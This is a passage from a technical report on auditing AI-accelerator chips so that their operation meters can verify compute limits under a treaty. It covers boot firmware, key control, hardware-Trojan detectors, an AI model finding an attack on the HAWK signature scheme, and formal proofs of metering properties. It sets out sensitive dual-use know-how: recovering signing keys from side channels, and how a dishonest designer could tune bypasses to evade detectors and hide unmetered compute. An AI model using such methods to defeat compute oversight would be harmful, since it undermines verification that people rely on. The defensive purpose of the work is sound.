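This chain of hashes has a weak point at the start, because no earlier stage checks the first one. Malicious boot firmware can report the hash of the honest version. To catch this, Baker and colleagues propose taking sample chips apart and scanning the memory that holds the first stage, which limits the slow and expensive work to a small area. That memory is often read-only, with its contents fixed during manufacture, so an update can't change the code after auditors have inspected the design. An update also can't fix flaws in that code, which is why Apple can't patch some that researchers have found in the boot memory of its devices.

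A correct measurement at start-up also doesn't show what the chip runs an hour later. Baker and colleagues list several ways to check that approved firmware stays in place. A firmware update could remove the option to switch off secure boot, which checks signatures at start-up. The verifier could send challenges at random times and demand quick answers. A hardware counter could count the clock cycles in which the chip runs without properly signed firmware. The counter seems the most useful of these for a metered chip, which could sign the cycle count together with the operation count. But the designer would build the counter too, so auditors would have to examine it as they would the meter.

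The verifier can't rely on hashes to check the circuit itself. It could rerun the programs that turn the RTL into a layout, but these may produce a different layout each time, even if the designer supplied the correct input. Auditors would have to show that the new layout contains the same logic as the designer's, and then that the chips match the designer's layout. Baker and colleagues say that automatically checking a scanned layout against the RTL still needs research.

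The declared performance needs a similar check. The verifier can estimate it by comparing the new chip with one it already knows. For a precise figure, it can work out from the scanned circuit how many operations the chip completes per clock cycle, and measure the clock speed from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. For example, 500,000 operations per cycle at two billion cycles per second gives a maximum of 10^15 operations per second.

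### Testing the design, and what earlier reviewers missed

Human reviewers can't read all of a large accelerator's RTL with equal care. Kibria, Farahmandi and Tehranipoor explain in *A Survey on SoC Security Verification Methods at the Pre-silicon Stage* that a manual review often covers a representative sample of the code, and that the result depends heavily on the reviewer's experience. There is also no standard measure of how secure a design is after the review. Sampling works reasonably well for habitual mistakes, which recur throughout the code, but badly for a bypass in one place. Reviewers who read a random 10% of the code have a 90% chance of never seeing the bypass, and may not recognise it if they do. Software that searches for hidden logic can cover more of the code, though it also misses some kinds.

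The critical part is easier to audit if it is small. Baker and colleagues note that the Linux operating system has millions of lines of code and that more than 1,000 vulnerabilities were found in it in recent years. Some hypervisors, the programs that keep customers' virtual machines apart on a shared server, have only tens of thousands of lines. A security expert they interviewed was confident that KVM, a widely used hypervisor, would be suitable for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing. For the same reason, a meter with its own small firmware is preferable to one that shares code with the rest of the accelerator.

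However, audits can miss flaws even in small, simple chips. EUCLEAK, a flaw disclosed in 2024, affected security chips from the German manufacturer Infineon that are used in passports, computers and YubiKeys, small devices that people use to log in to their accounts. Many of these chips are certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which accredited laboratories test a product and a public body certifies the result. Roche (2024) found in *EUCLEAK* that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations, all at the two highest of the scheme's five levels of vulnerability testing.

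The flaw was in the way the chips made signatures. To sign a message with hash h, the chip picks a new secret number k, derives a public number r from it, and computes

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

where d is the private key and n is a fixed public number. It then publishes r and s. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula to get the key, d = (s·k − h)·r⁻¹ mod n. Infineon's code took slightly longer to compute k⁻¹ for some values of k than for others, and Roche was able to work out k by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The measurements took a few minutes and the calculation about 24 hours, which Roche thought more engineering could cut to less than one.

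The 80 evaluations can't have been 80 independent chances to find the flaw. If each had even a 10% chance of finding it, the probability of all 80 missing it would be 0.9^80, or about 1 in 4,600. More likely, evaluators relied on one another's earlier results for the same code, or none of them knew to look for this weakness. Roche believes that nobody had previously shown this version of the inversion algorithm to be vulnerable to such measurements. A chip verifier should therefore give little weight to the number of certificates a block has, and would do better to pay several teams to attack it without seeing one another's work.

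EUCLEAK was an accident, so it isn't evidence that evaluators would miss deliberate sabotage. The attack requires physical access to the device and expensive equipment, which limits the risk to most YubiKey owners. The same kind of flaw would matter more to a treaty verifier, because an operator that wants to under-report its computing already has the chips. If their root of trust had this flaw, the operator could extract the secret key and sign any total it liked.

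The signature algorithm itself can also turn out to be weak, even if the chip computes it perfectly. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes a much better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography. For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering the key from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

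HAWK hides its key in a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Claude found a symmetry of that lattice that nobody had exploited. Straznickas and Weis (2026) used it to prove that an attacker can recover the key by repeatedly finding the shortest vector in lattices of only n/2 + 1 dimensions, where n is 256 for HAWK-256. The difficulty still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so the larger versions remained impractical to break. But HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to reach its intended strength, and its main attraction was efficiency. According to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), the designers had known about the attack since June and withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the attack became public on 28 July.

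Leo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks by human cryptographers nearly succeeded. A human researcher reached similar results later that week. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

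This is a strong argument for having the best available AI models search the chip's design during an audit, in addition to human reviewers. Cost is not much of an obstacle. Fifty searches at $100,000 each would cost $5 million, whereas the 29,000 chips needed for a training run of 10^26 operations would cost over $700 million at an assumed $25,000 each.

The HAWK result doesn't show that Claude would find a bypass in an accelerator. HAWK's specification is public and far shorter than a chip's RTL, and its designers wanted people to attack it. A dishonest designer could run the same models on its own chip before the audit and keep revising the bypass until the models no longer detected it. If a model does report a bypass, auditors can easily confirm it by simulating the suspected path and checking whether the count goes up. Less concrete findings can take longer to check than to discover.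 Claude took a week to find an improved attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard encryption algorithm, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

### Control of the keys

Each chip should generate its own secret key, so that the designer can't keep a copy. But the designer also designed the random-number circuit that produces the key. Suppose the circuit's output looks random but can start from only 2^32 different states. At a million tries per second, someone who knew this could try every possible key in 72 minutes and find the one that matches the chip's public key. Auditors therefore have to examine the random-number circuit as carefully as the meter.

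The verifier could also contribute to the signing key. With signatures based on elliptic curves, like those in the Infineon chips, a chip can choose a secret number a and publish the matching public key. The verifier then loads a second secret number b at the factory, and from then on the chip signs with a + b. The verifier can calculate the public key for a + b without knowing a, so it can tell whether the chip used b. A designer that had predicted a would still not know the signing key, provided that the chip never leaked b.

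The designer usually has the authority to sign firmware, which is just as dangerous because it lets the designer replace the firmware on every chip overnight. Baker and colleagues conclude that the verifier needs a secure way to revoke keys, which they note is already a common feature of cryptographic systems. Revocation works well against theft, since the designer will want to report a stolen key. It works less well when the designer misuses its own key, because there is no theft to report.

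It would be safer for the chip to accept new firmware only if both the designer and the verifier had signed it. Caliptra already checks two signatures, one from the chip's vendor and one from the machine's owner. The designer could reasonably object that the verifier might delay an urgent fix, or refuse one to put a rival's data centres at a disadvantage. Time limits and an appeals body would reduce this risk but not eliminate it.

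Revoking an attestation key is easy, because the verifier just stops accepting its signatures. Revoking a key that signs firmware is harder, because every chip has to stop trusting it, usually by burning a fuse, and the company whose key the verifier wants to revoke holds the chips. The signed report would have to list the keys that the chip still accepts, so that the verifier could disregard any chip that had not burned the fuse. Revoking a key also can't correct the totals that the chip signed while someone else had a copy of the key.

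### Changes after approval

An approval covers one version of a chip, and designers change their chips often. Under Common Criteria, a manufacturer that makes a minor change can submit its own analysis of what the change affects and ask for certificate maintenance instead of a full evaluation. Infineon's chips went through certificate maintenance slightly fewer than 30 times between 2010 and 2024, according to a passage from Roche's paper that a reader posted under Schneier on Security's *YubiKey Side-Channel Attack* (2024). This is reasonable if the manufacturer is honest, but a verifier that suspects the designer would have to decide for itself which changes are minor.

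Firmware changes most often. For each update, the verifier would review the source code changes, compile the new code, record its hash and add the verifier's signature. The chip should also block the installation of older versions, for instance by burning a fuse that raises the lowest version number it accepts. Otherwise, an operator could reinstall approved firmware with a since-discovered flaw.

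Some repairs are too urgent to review before they are installed. The verifier could approve an emergency update for three days and assume that the chips ran at full speed throughout. For 10,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second, that would add 2.6 × 10^24 operations to the total, or 2.6% of a 10^26 limit. An honest operator could do this occasionally and stay within the limit, but declaring an emergency every week would soon use it up.

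Chip revisions are rarer but harder to follow. Designers often fix faults in their first chips by changing only the metal wiring, because new masks for the transistors would cost more. They leave spare gates on the chip for this purpose. Moving a few wires is enough to disconnect a meter, so the verifier can't assume that a small revision is harmless. It has to compare the new circuit with the approved one and take new samples from production.

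Fuse settings can change what a chip does without new masks or firmware. Designers use fuses to turn off faulty sections, sell one chip as several products and close test modes. OpenTitan's design includes a state for chips that customers return as faulty, which restores test access that engineers don't have on production chips. The verifier should approve a list of permitted settings, test the fourth claim under each one and require the chip to include its fuse settings in every signed report.

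| Change or event | What the verifier should do |
|---|---|
| New firmware | Review the differences, compile the code and sign the new version |
| Wiring-only revision | Compare the circuit with the approved one and sample new chips |
| New transistor layout or foundry | Repeat the audit for every block that changed or connects to one that did |
| New fuse settings | Test the fourth claim again in each new setting |
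| Suspected leak of a key | Revoke it and recheck all totals signed since the last date it was known to be safe |
| New attack on the algorithm or on a similar chip | Find out whether it applies, and replace or stop trusting the affected part |

Attacks on similar products deserve particular attention. Roche first worked out Infineon's method on a programmable smart card from another company, Feitian, because it contained a similar chip, and then attacked a YubiKey. SC Media reports that Roche began disclosing the flaw on 19 April 2024 and that Infineon confirmed on 26 July that it had tested a patch. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) notes that YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are safe from this attack. But owners can't update a YubiKey's firmware, so older ones remain vulnerable.

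*Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a December 2026 result, a theoretical quantum attack on the type of lattice that underlies ML-DSA, a US standard for signatures. ML-DSA itself remains secure against the attack. Caliptra added support for ML-DSA in its second version. A verifier has no reason to revoke keys over this result, but it should find out which chips sign with ML-DSA and whether a firmware update could move them to another algorithm. If the algorithm is fixed in a chip's circuits, the only remedy for a future break would be to stop trusting that chip's signatures.

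## Searching the design for hidden logic

Reviewers can read only part of the RTL closely, so an audit also needs software that searches the whole design for possible hardware Trojans. Such software can find suspicious circuitry fairly quickly, but it can't show that a design has no Trojan. Showing that requires a proof covering every state the chip can reach.

### Why ordinary tests miss a rare trigger

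Engineers test a design mainly by running test programs on a simulated chip and comparing the results with the specification. A Trojan passes these tests if none of them sets off its trigger. Suppose the trigger on the example accelerator is a single 64-bit data value, one of about 1.8 × 10^19 possibilities. A tester who tried a billion random values per second would need about 585 years on average to hit the right one, and simulations of a large chip run far more slowly than that.

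With 10,000 finished chips testing in parallel, the verifier could expect to find the trigger value in about three weeks, provided it knew where to feed the values in. A 128-bit trigger would make the search infeasible again, because it would take 1.8 × 10^19 times as long. The trigger could also depend on what the chip has in its memory, and tests can cover only a tiny fraction of a chip's possible states. Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010) calculate in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* that a processor with 16 registers and 80 kilobytes of cache has at least 2^655,872 of them.

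Engineers often judge how thorough their tests are by code coverage, the share of RTL lines that the tests execute. It helps with ordinary bugs, but Hicks and colleagues found that it missed some of the Trojans they built. A test can execute a line without trying every combination of values that the line might receive.

### Tools that look for idle logic

Unused circuit identification (UCI), the method that Hicks and colleagues introduced, takes advantage of the Trojan's need to stay quiet. A Trojan that changed an output during testing would give itself away, so logic that never affects an output deserves suspicion. UCI needs the RTL and a set of tests, and works as follows:

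1. List every pair of signals in which data flows from the first to the second, directly or through other logic.
2. Simulate the design while it runs the tests.
3. Strike out a pair as soon as its two signals differ, after allowing for any delay between them.
4. Flag the logic between the pairs that remain, because a plain wire would have given the same results in every test.

On the example accelerator, hidden logic might normally pass the number of new operations to the meter unchanged, but pass zero once its trigger fires. During testing, the number going in always equals the number coming out, so UCI would flag the logic in between.

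Hicks and colleagues added three Trojans to Leon3, an open-source processor. One gave ordinary programs the operating system's privileges, one gave them access to protected memory, and one was the trigger for an attack that runs hidden code. UCI identified all three. A companion system, BlueChip, replaced the flagged logic with wires and ran software whenever the removed logic would have acted. It stopped all three attacks, and the computer kept working after two of them.

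UCI also flags legitimate logic that the tests don't exercise, so the number of false alarms depends on the tests. Hicks and colleagues assumed that one or a few employees were malicious and that the engineers who ran the final tests were honest. A treaty verifier can't assume those engineers are honest when the designer itself is the suspect, so it would have to write its own tests, or at least check the designer's.

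FANCI, a tool that researchers at Columbia University published in 2013, avoids this dependence because it needs only the netlist. It estimates how much influence each input has over each wire. For a wire f that depends on several inputs, the control value of input x is

CV(x) = the fraction of settings of the other inputs for which flipping x changes f

Flipping either input of a circuit that adds two bits always changes the last digit of the sum, so each input has a control value of 1. In a circuit that compares 64 bits with a secret value, flipping one bit matters only if the other 63 already match, so its control value is 1/2^63, or about 10^-19. FANCI estimates control values from random samples and flags wires whose inputs have almost no influence on them.

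FANCI's developers reported that it flagged every backdoor in the Trust-Hub collection of test circuits, and that in most designs it marked less than 1% of wires as suspicious. Even 1% can be a lot to check. On one Trust-Hub display controller with about 70,000 gates, FANCI flags 706 gates, of which five belong to the Trojan.

VeriTrust, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, also dates from 2013 but, like UCI, uses test results. It records which combinations of inputs each piece of logic received during testing, then checks whether removing an input would have changed any test result. If not, the input had no visible purpose and may be part of a trigger. VeriTrust found every Trojan in its developers' evaluation. Its false alarms, like UCI's, depend on how thorough the tests are.

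Researchers later built Trojans that escaped UCI. By the end of 2014, others had published Trojans that escaped both FANCI and VeriTrust. All three tools are still useful for explaining what a search can look for, but a verifier couldn't rely on them today.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Many recent detectors learn from examples. One kind, the graph neural network, treats the circuit as a graph whose nodes are signals and operations. Each node starts with a few numbers that describe it. In each round, the network combines those numbers with the neighbours' numbers, so after two rounds they reflect everything within two steps of the node. The network then combines all the nodes' numbers to classify the whole design. *TROJAN-GUARD* (Thorat, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to graphs made from RTL. Its best network used two rounds and found 92.3% of the Trojans. A version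 with five rounds, which draws on more of the circuit around each node, found only 70.7%.

Language models can read the RTL directly. *TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang et al., 2025) uses models that other researchers had trained further on chip source code to convert each module (a self-contained block of RTL) and each line into a list of numbers. A small separate program then uses those numbers to decide whether the module or line belongs to a Trojan. In the same paper, GPT-4o caught 94% of Trojans when simply asked whether a module contained one. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models are far stronger, so asking directly probably works better now.

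The verifier should search the netlist as well, because somebody could add a Trojan after auditors have approved the RTL. The netlist is harder to search in one respect, because synthesis software merges and rearranges logic. A Trojan that occupies a few lines of RTL may end up mixed in with thousands of ordinary gates.

The tool in *ADVERSARIAL* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2026) rewrites the netlist using only AND gates and inverters, then trains a model on the connections in that same chip. The model learns which patterns are common and ranks every gate by how unusual its surroundings are. It needs no examples of Trojans. LoRD, the tool in *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026), instead uses handwritten rules for ten known types of Trojan. One rule looks for storage elements that hold the previous input and feed a comparison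 that can force a reset.

| Tool | Input | What it flags | Test set | Trojans found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TROJAN-GUARD | RTL, as a graph | Whole designs | 51 designs, 40 with Trojans | 92.3% | 1.3% of alarms |
| TrojanLoC | RTL, as text | Modules and lines | 4,407 modules, about 80% with Trojans | 99% of modules with Trojans | About 1% of alarms |
| ADVERSARIAL | Netlist | Gates, ranked by suspicion | Largest design: 9.87 million nodes, 171 in Trojans | 90% of Trojan nodes in the top tenth | Nearly all of the top tenth |
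| LoRD | Netlist | Ten known types of Trojan | 60 netlists, 40 with Trojans | 40 of 40 | 1 of 20 clean netlists |

The TROJAN-GUARD figures are based on very little data. Thorat and colleagues tested on 11 held-out designs at a time, only two of them clean, and averaged the results of five such rounds. Trojans were also so common in the collection that labeling every design as infected would have been right 78% of the time.

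TrojanLoC had a much larger test set, but Trojans were just as common in it, so false alarms made up a smaller share of all alarms than they would in an audit. About 880 of its test modules were clean. If 1% of its alarms were false, it wrongly flagged roughly 35 of these modules, or 4%. At the same rates, in an accelerator with 5,000 modules, one of which contains a bypass, the tool would almost certainly flag that module, along with about 200 clean ones.

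The AI model GPT-4.1 wrote all of TrojanLoC's Trojans by editing clean designs that mostly came from public code. Xiao and colleagues removed telltale comments and names, but the detector may still have learned to recognise GPT-4.1's style. The modules were also small, averaging about 110 lines, and each came from a design with a single top-level module. A tool that judges modules one at a time can't determine whether every matrix operation reaches the meter, because that depends on the wiring between many modules.

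TrojanLoC's ability to point to particular lines may be more useful than its verdicts. Xiao and colleagues report that the real Trojan lines consistently ranked among the most suspicious 3–5%. In an accelerator with a million lines of RTL, reviewers would have to read 30,000 to 50,000 lines, which is realistic.

LoRD's test was stricter in one way, because its 60 netlists came from a 2025 contest run by Cadence, a maker of chip design software, and contestants did not have them while they built their tools. The five best teams passed only 70% of the clean netlists, and every team, like LoRD, wrongly flagged the same netlist. Nader Tehrani and colleagues also trained a small language model on the contest's practice examples. It found 83% of the gates in the Trojans, but 80% of the gates it marked were not part of a Trojan. LoRD found 96% of the Trojan gates, and about 4% of the gates it marked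 were not part of a Trojan. LoRD processed all 60 netlists in less than a minute.

These are excellent results for known types of Trojan. But LoRD's rules came from the published source code of those ten types, so the test gives no evidence about how well it detects others. Even for those ten, catching 40 out of 40 is statistically compatible with a long-run miss rate of up to about 7%.

ADVERSARIAL is more relevant to a designer's bypass because it works without prior knowledge of what the Trojan looks like. It can also handle much larger designs than most earlier detectors could. Its largest test design combined a processor with an encryption circuit. Inspecting the top-ranked 10% of nodes would have uncovered 154 of the 171 Trojan nodes, but that 10% is 987,000 nodes. Results on some small circuits were much worse. On one with about 3,600 nodes, the top 10% contained only a tenth of the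 Trojan nodes.

An AI accelerator is far bigger. If a quarter of an H100's 80 billion transistors formed ordinary logic, at four transistors per gate, it would have 5 billion gates, 10% of which is 500 million. Inspectors would have less to examine than that, because an accelerator repeats the same blocks many times and they could examine one copy of each after confirming that the copies match. They also don't have to find every gate of a Trojan, since one is enough to lead them to the rest. In a circuit of 1,017 nodes, the first Trojan gate was 34th on ADVERSARIAL's list.

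Test circuitry is harder to handle because it sits idle in normal use and has unusual connections, so it looks a lot like a Trojan. Popryho and colleagues recommend removing it from the netlist before running the search, and the Trust-Hub circuits they used contained none. Removing it is sensible when a company wants to check a supplier's work, but in the example accelerator, a test mode that still works in production would be one of the simplest bypasses. Auditors would have to check the removed circuitry separately against the designer's list of test modes.

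### Trust-Hub and a designer who knows the detector

Trust-Hub is a public website that hosts circuits into which researchers have inserted Trojans, many paired with a clean version. The circuits include encryption engines, small processors and controllers for serial ports. Laboratories can test their tools on the same circuits. Eight of the ten Trojan types in the 2025 contest came from Trust-Hub.

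Researchers have tended to use only a small part of the collection. Thorat and colleagues point out that many studies tested their detectors on just three families of circuits: the AES encryption engine, the PIC microcontroller and an RS232 serial port. When Thorat's team repeated such a test on the PIC circuits, they had so few examples that their own network overfitted, learning the particular examples and not what Trojans have in common. Nader Tehrani and colleagues suggest that limited testing may also explain the high accuracy reported for some detectors based on language models.

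Xiao and colleagues ran two older graph neural networks on their new test set, and the results suggest that detectors can do poorly on unfamiliar Trojans. GNN4TJ couldn't process 14% of the designs and classified only 27% of the rest correctly. TrojanSAINT couldn't process 21% and was right about 80% of the rest, roughly the score that always answering "Trojan" would give. Some of the failures were due to format, since many of the designs were fragments that the older tools couldn't convert into graphs or netlists. A verifier would have similar trouble with a real accelerator.

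A more basic problem is that nobody designed the standard Trust-Hub Trojans to escape the tools that now find them. A dishonest designer could test its Trojans against those tools before the audit, just as it could against AI models. In *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods*, Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues (2014) tested FANCI in an exercise that set attackers against defenders for a similar reason, noting that tests on benchmarks and academically known attacks aren't always equivalent to a contest with a live attacker. Knechtel, Sinanoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs*, report that automatically generated Trojans evaded graph-neural-network detectors 83% of the time.

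The verifier can reduce the designer's advantage by requiring it to submit the final RTL and netlist, or a hash of them, before the verifier chooses its tools. At least one of those tools should be private. The designer would learn something from each result, so a private tool would become less useful over time and the verifier would need to keep developing new ones. Because an accelerator may stay in service for years, the verifier should also keep access to the approved files and search them again as tools improve. A designer considering a bypass would then have to evade future tools as well as current ones.

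The verifier also needs to know how well its tools work on the chip in question. It could pay an independent team to hide meter-affecting Trojans in copies of the accelerator's design, then count how many the searchers find. A score of 15 out of 20 on this test would be much more relevant than any Trust-Hub score. It would still depend on how well the team hid the Trojans, and a designer with years to prepare might hide its own better.

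### Searching a chip without its design files

A rival state may have to judge an accelerator whose designer refuses to disclose anything. It can still buy or borrow chips and run programs on them. Most methods for examining a finished chip, such as comparing its power use or timing with that of a clean one, need either a reference chip or knowledge of the design. Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026), in *COVERT*, tried to do without both for bought-in processors. Their method borrows knowledge from a similar processor whose RTL is public:

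1. Choose an open-source design with the same instruction set, the list of commands that programs can give the processor.
2. Simulate ordinary programs on it and find signals that rarely change or rarely take one of their values.
3. Trace each rare signal back to the instructions that affect it, and have a language model describe the event in words, for instance "misaligned memory access".
4. Have the language model write a program that causes the event, run it in simulation, and return any errors to the model until the program works.
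5. Run the finished programs on the processor under suspicion.

Hasan and colleagues start from the idea that a Trojan's trigger probably depends on rare events, and that processors with the same instruction set share many of them. They developed about 500 programs on one OpenRISC processor and tried them on a second, Marocchino, which has the same instruction set but a different internal design. The programs triggered 253 of Marocchino's 304 rarest events, or 83%. They triggered all of those in the part that decodes instructions and about 79% in the parts that fetch instructions and access memory. On PicoRV32, a simpler processor with another instruction set, translated versions of the programs triggered 85% of the rarest events.

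These percentages are less reassuring than they sound. An event counted as one of the rarest if the signal changed, or took its less common value, in no more than 5% of clock cycles, but a 64-bit trigger value would turn up by chance about once in 10^19 tries. Hasan and colleagues also tested combinations of events with an estimated joint probability as low as 5 × 10^-16, and triggered between 60% and nearly 100% of them, depending on the part of the processor. But they built these combinations from events they already knew about, and a feature found only in the suspect chip could have rare events of its own.

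Detecting a Trojan also requires noticing its effect once it has been triggered. This is easier on a metered accelerator because the verifier writes the test program, and so can calculate how many operations it performs and compare that number with the signed count. If the program performs 10^12 multiplications and additions and the meter reports 9 × 10^11, the verifier has found a fault without knowing anything about the circuit.

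So far COVERT has worked only in simulation, on small open-source processors that Hasan and colleagues treated as sealed. Applying it to an AI accelerator would require a full public description of the instruction set and a similar open design. Nvidia documents only part of the instruction set its GPUs actually execute, and Google doesn't publish a full one for the TPU. Without these, the verifier could write demanding test programs by hand and watch the count, but it would have little idea how much of the chip it had tested.

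### Acting on a clean result or an alarm

The value of a clean result depends mostly on how likely the search was to catch this particular designer. Suppose the verifier initially puts the chance that a design contains a Trojan at 10%, and its search catches 90% of Trojans and passes 95% of clean designs. A clean result then lowers that chance to about 1.2%. If the designer's Trojans evaded the search 83% of the time, as in the survey by Knechtel and colleagues, the same result would lower it only to about 9%.

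A clean result is therefore decent evidence against a Trojan that is careless, copied from the literature, or added by a single employee without much preparation, but weak evidence against a bypass that the company planned from the start. It reveals very little about bypasses that aren't hidden logic, such as a copied key or an unmetered circuit in constant use. The verifier can reasonably use a clean result to decide where its reviewers should spend their time, but shouldn't treat it as a reason to drop any other check on the meter or the root of trust.

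An alarm justifies a closer look but shouldn't by itself count against the designer, because error handling, power management and circuits that switch off idle parts of the chip can all look suspicious. Auditors who have the design files can often resolve an alarm by forcing the suspected trigger signal on in simulation, which doesn't require knowing the trigger value. If the count stays correct, the logic is probably harmless to metering, although it might still leak a key.

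If the count goes wrong, auditors have to find out whether a real chip could reach that state. If they find a sequence of inputs that takes it there, one of the four claims is false and the chip should fail the audit. Sometimes nobody will be able to settle this before the foundry has to make the masks. The designer could then remove the suspect logic, much as BlueChip did, and show that the accelerator still passes its tests.

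## Proving that no computation escapes the meter

A search can miss any bypass that its tools don't recognise. A proof doesn't require the verifier to know what a bypass looks like. The verifier states what the meter must do, and software either proves that the RTL always does it or finds a case in which it doesn't, however rare the trigger. The hard parts are stating the requirement completely and getting a proof for a design as large as an AI accelerator.

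### How property checking works

At any moment every storage element on a chip holds a 0 or a 1, and together these bits make up the chip's state. The RTL determines the next state from the current state s and the inputs x:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), x(t))

A property is a statement about these values, for instance that a certain number never falls. Property-checking software combines f with the negation of the property into one large logical formula. It passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true. If the solver finds such values, they are a counterexample, a case in which the chip breaks the property. If the solver shows that none exist, the property holds.

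The solver analyzes the formula instead of trying values one by one. Random testing would take centuries to hit a 64-bit trigger value, but the RTL contains that value, so a solver can usually work back to it from the wrong result.

How much a proof covers depends on the states it starts from. *Formal Security Verification of Hardware* (Kunz, Stoffel and colleagues, 2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity agency, compares several approaches. Classical model checking covers every state the chip can reach, but it handles only a few hundred bits of state, and one module of a modern chip can have hundreds of thousands. Bounded model checking handles much larger designs by starting from a known state, often reset, and checking the chip's behavior for a limited number of cycles. On a chip that runs at two billion cycles per second, a bound of 1,000 cycles covers half a microsecond, so the check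 would miss a Trojan that activates after an hour.

Interval property checking examines a short window of cycles from every starting state, including states the chip could reach only after running for a long time. A proof about a single cycle therefore holds for as long as the chip runs. The method can raise false alarms, because the solver may pick a starting state that the real chip can never reach. Engineers then have to find an invariant, a fact that is true in every reachable state, and prove it before the checker may rely on it. Kunz and colleagues report that engineers used this method to verify large parts of Infineon's TriCore, a processor for cars with more than 130,000 lines of code. They proved almost all of the properties, each within a few minutes.

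### The four claims as properties

The four claims about the example accelerator translate fairly directly into properties that must hold in every clock cycle t after the factory burns the fuses.

| Claim | Property |
|---|---|
| 1 (counting) | count(t+1) = count(t) + operations(t) |
| 2 (overwriting) | count(t+1) ≥ count(t), including during resets and sleep |
| 3 (signing) | If a signature starts in cycle t, the signed number equals count(t) and the signed nonce is the verifier's latest |
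| 4 (modes) | The fuses stay burned, and the other three properties hold for every setting of the test, debug and firmware-controlled registers |

If the counting property holds in every cycle, the count equals the total number of operations, which is the guarantee a treaty needs. A real meter would lag slightly because reports take time to cross the chip. With a three-cycle lag, the property becomes count(t+1) = count(t) + operations(t−3). A signed total could then miss the last three cycles of work, a negligible 1.5 million operations on a chip that completes 500,000 per cycle.

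The overwriting property follows from the counting property but is worth proving separately, because engineers commonly switch off property checks while a reset signal is on and would then miss a bypass that briefly reset only the meter. The count also has to survive a power cut, so the chip must keep it in permanent memory or sign a restart number along with it. Even a correct meter fails the overwriting property at first, because a checker that can start from any state will start a 96-bit counter at its maximum and show it returning to zero. The verifier can reasonably assume that the count is below 2^95, which no chip could reach in service.

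Most of the difficulty is in the term operations(t). If the verifier takes it from the signal that the designer wired to the meter, the counting property only shows that the meter can add. An uncounted data path would pass, because it never sends that signal. The verifier has to build its own definition from the circuits that do the work:

operations(t) = w₁·v₁(t) + w₂·v₂(t) + …

The definition has one term for each circuit that can multiply matrices. The value vᵢ(t) is 1 if circuit i delivers a result in cycle t and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the number of operations needed to produce each result, such as 8,192 for multiplying two 16 × 16 matrices. If the definition omits a circuit or understates wᵢ, the software will prove the wrong statement without reporting an error.

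### A failed proof and its counterexample

Suppose the meter has a one-bit register called pause, which factory engineers use to freeze the count during tests. The RTL describes it with two rules:

- If pause is 1, the count stays the same. Otherwise it rises by reported(t), the number that the matrix units send to the meter.
- Firmware can set pause to 1 when the test mode is open, or in the single cycle when the chip wakes from sleep. Otherwise pause keeps its value.

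The designer explains that firmware needs the waking exception to restore its settings. Burned fuses keep the test mode closed, and every restart sets pause to 0.

Auditors ask the checker to prove the counting property for any starting state with burned fuses. It fails at once. The solver starts with pause at 1 and the count at 1,000, lets a matrix unit complete 8,192 operations, and the count stays at 1,000. This could be a false alarm, because pause may never be 1 on a chip with burned fuses. The auditors therefore propose an invariant:

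if the fuses are burned, pause = 0

They try to prove it by induction, which takes two steps. The invariant must be true after a restart, and if it is true in one cycle, it must still be true in the next. It is true after a restart. The second step fails, and the checker returns a state in which the chip is waking and firmware writes to pause. Chips in service do go to sleep and wake up, so this can really happen. Putting the two results together gives a complete counterexample:

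| Cycle | What happens | pause | Operations completed | count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The chip wakes and firmware writes 1 to the pause register | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | A matrix unit finishes an instruction | 1 | 8,192 | 1,000 |
| 2 | The count should now be 9,192 | 1 | 8,192 | 1,000 |

From then on, the meter doesn't count the chip's computation until someone restarts the chip. A simulation would have revealed this only if a test happened to write to that register in the right cycle.

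If the designer removes the exception for waking, the induction succeeds. Pause is 0 after a restart, and with the test mode closed nothing can set it to 1, so the count always rises by reported(t). The auditors still have to prove that reported(t) equals operations(t), using their own definition of operations(t). If the chip has a matrix unit with no wire to the meter, the checker will return a cycle in which that unit delivers a result, operations(t) is 8,192 and reported(t) is 0.

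### Tracking where information flows

Some requirements are about influence. Firmware, for example, should have no way of affecting the count except by starting work on the matrix units. The general form of this requirement is non-interference, which means that changing a source never changes a sink. For a circuit f with source X and other inputs P, it requires

f(P, X) = f(P, X′) for all P, X and X′

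*Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways to check whether a source can influence a sink. In self-composition, engineers take two copies of the design, give them the same ordinary inputs but different source values, and use a property checker to prove that the sinks always match. In taint tracking, they use one copy and give every signal a taint bit, which is 1 if the source may have influenced that signal.

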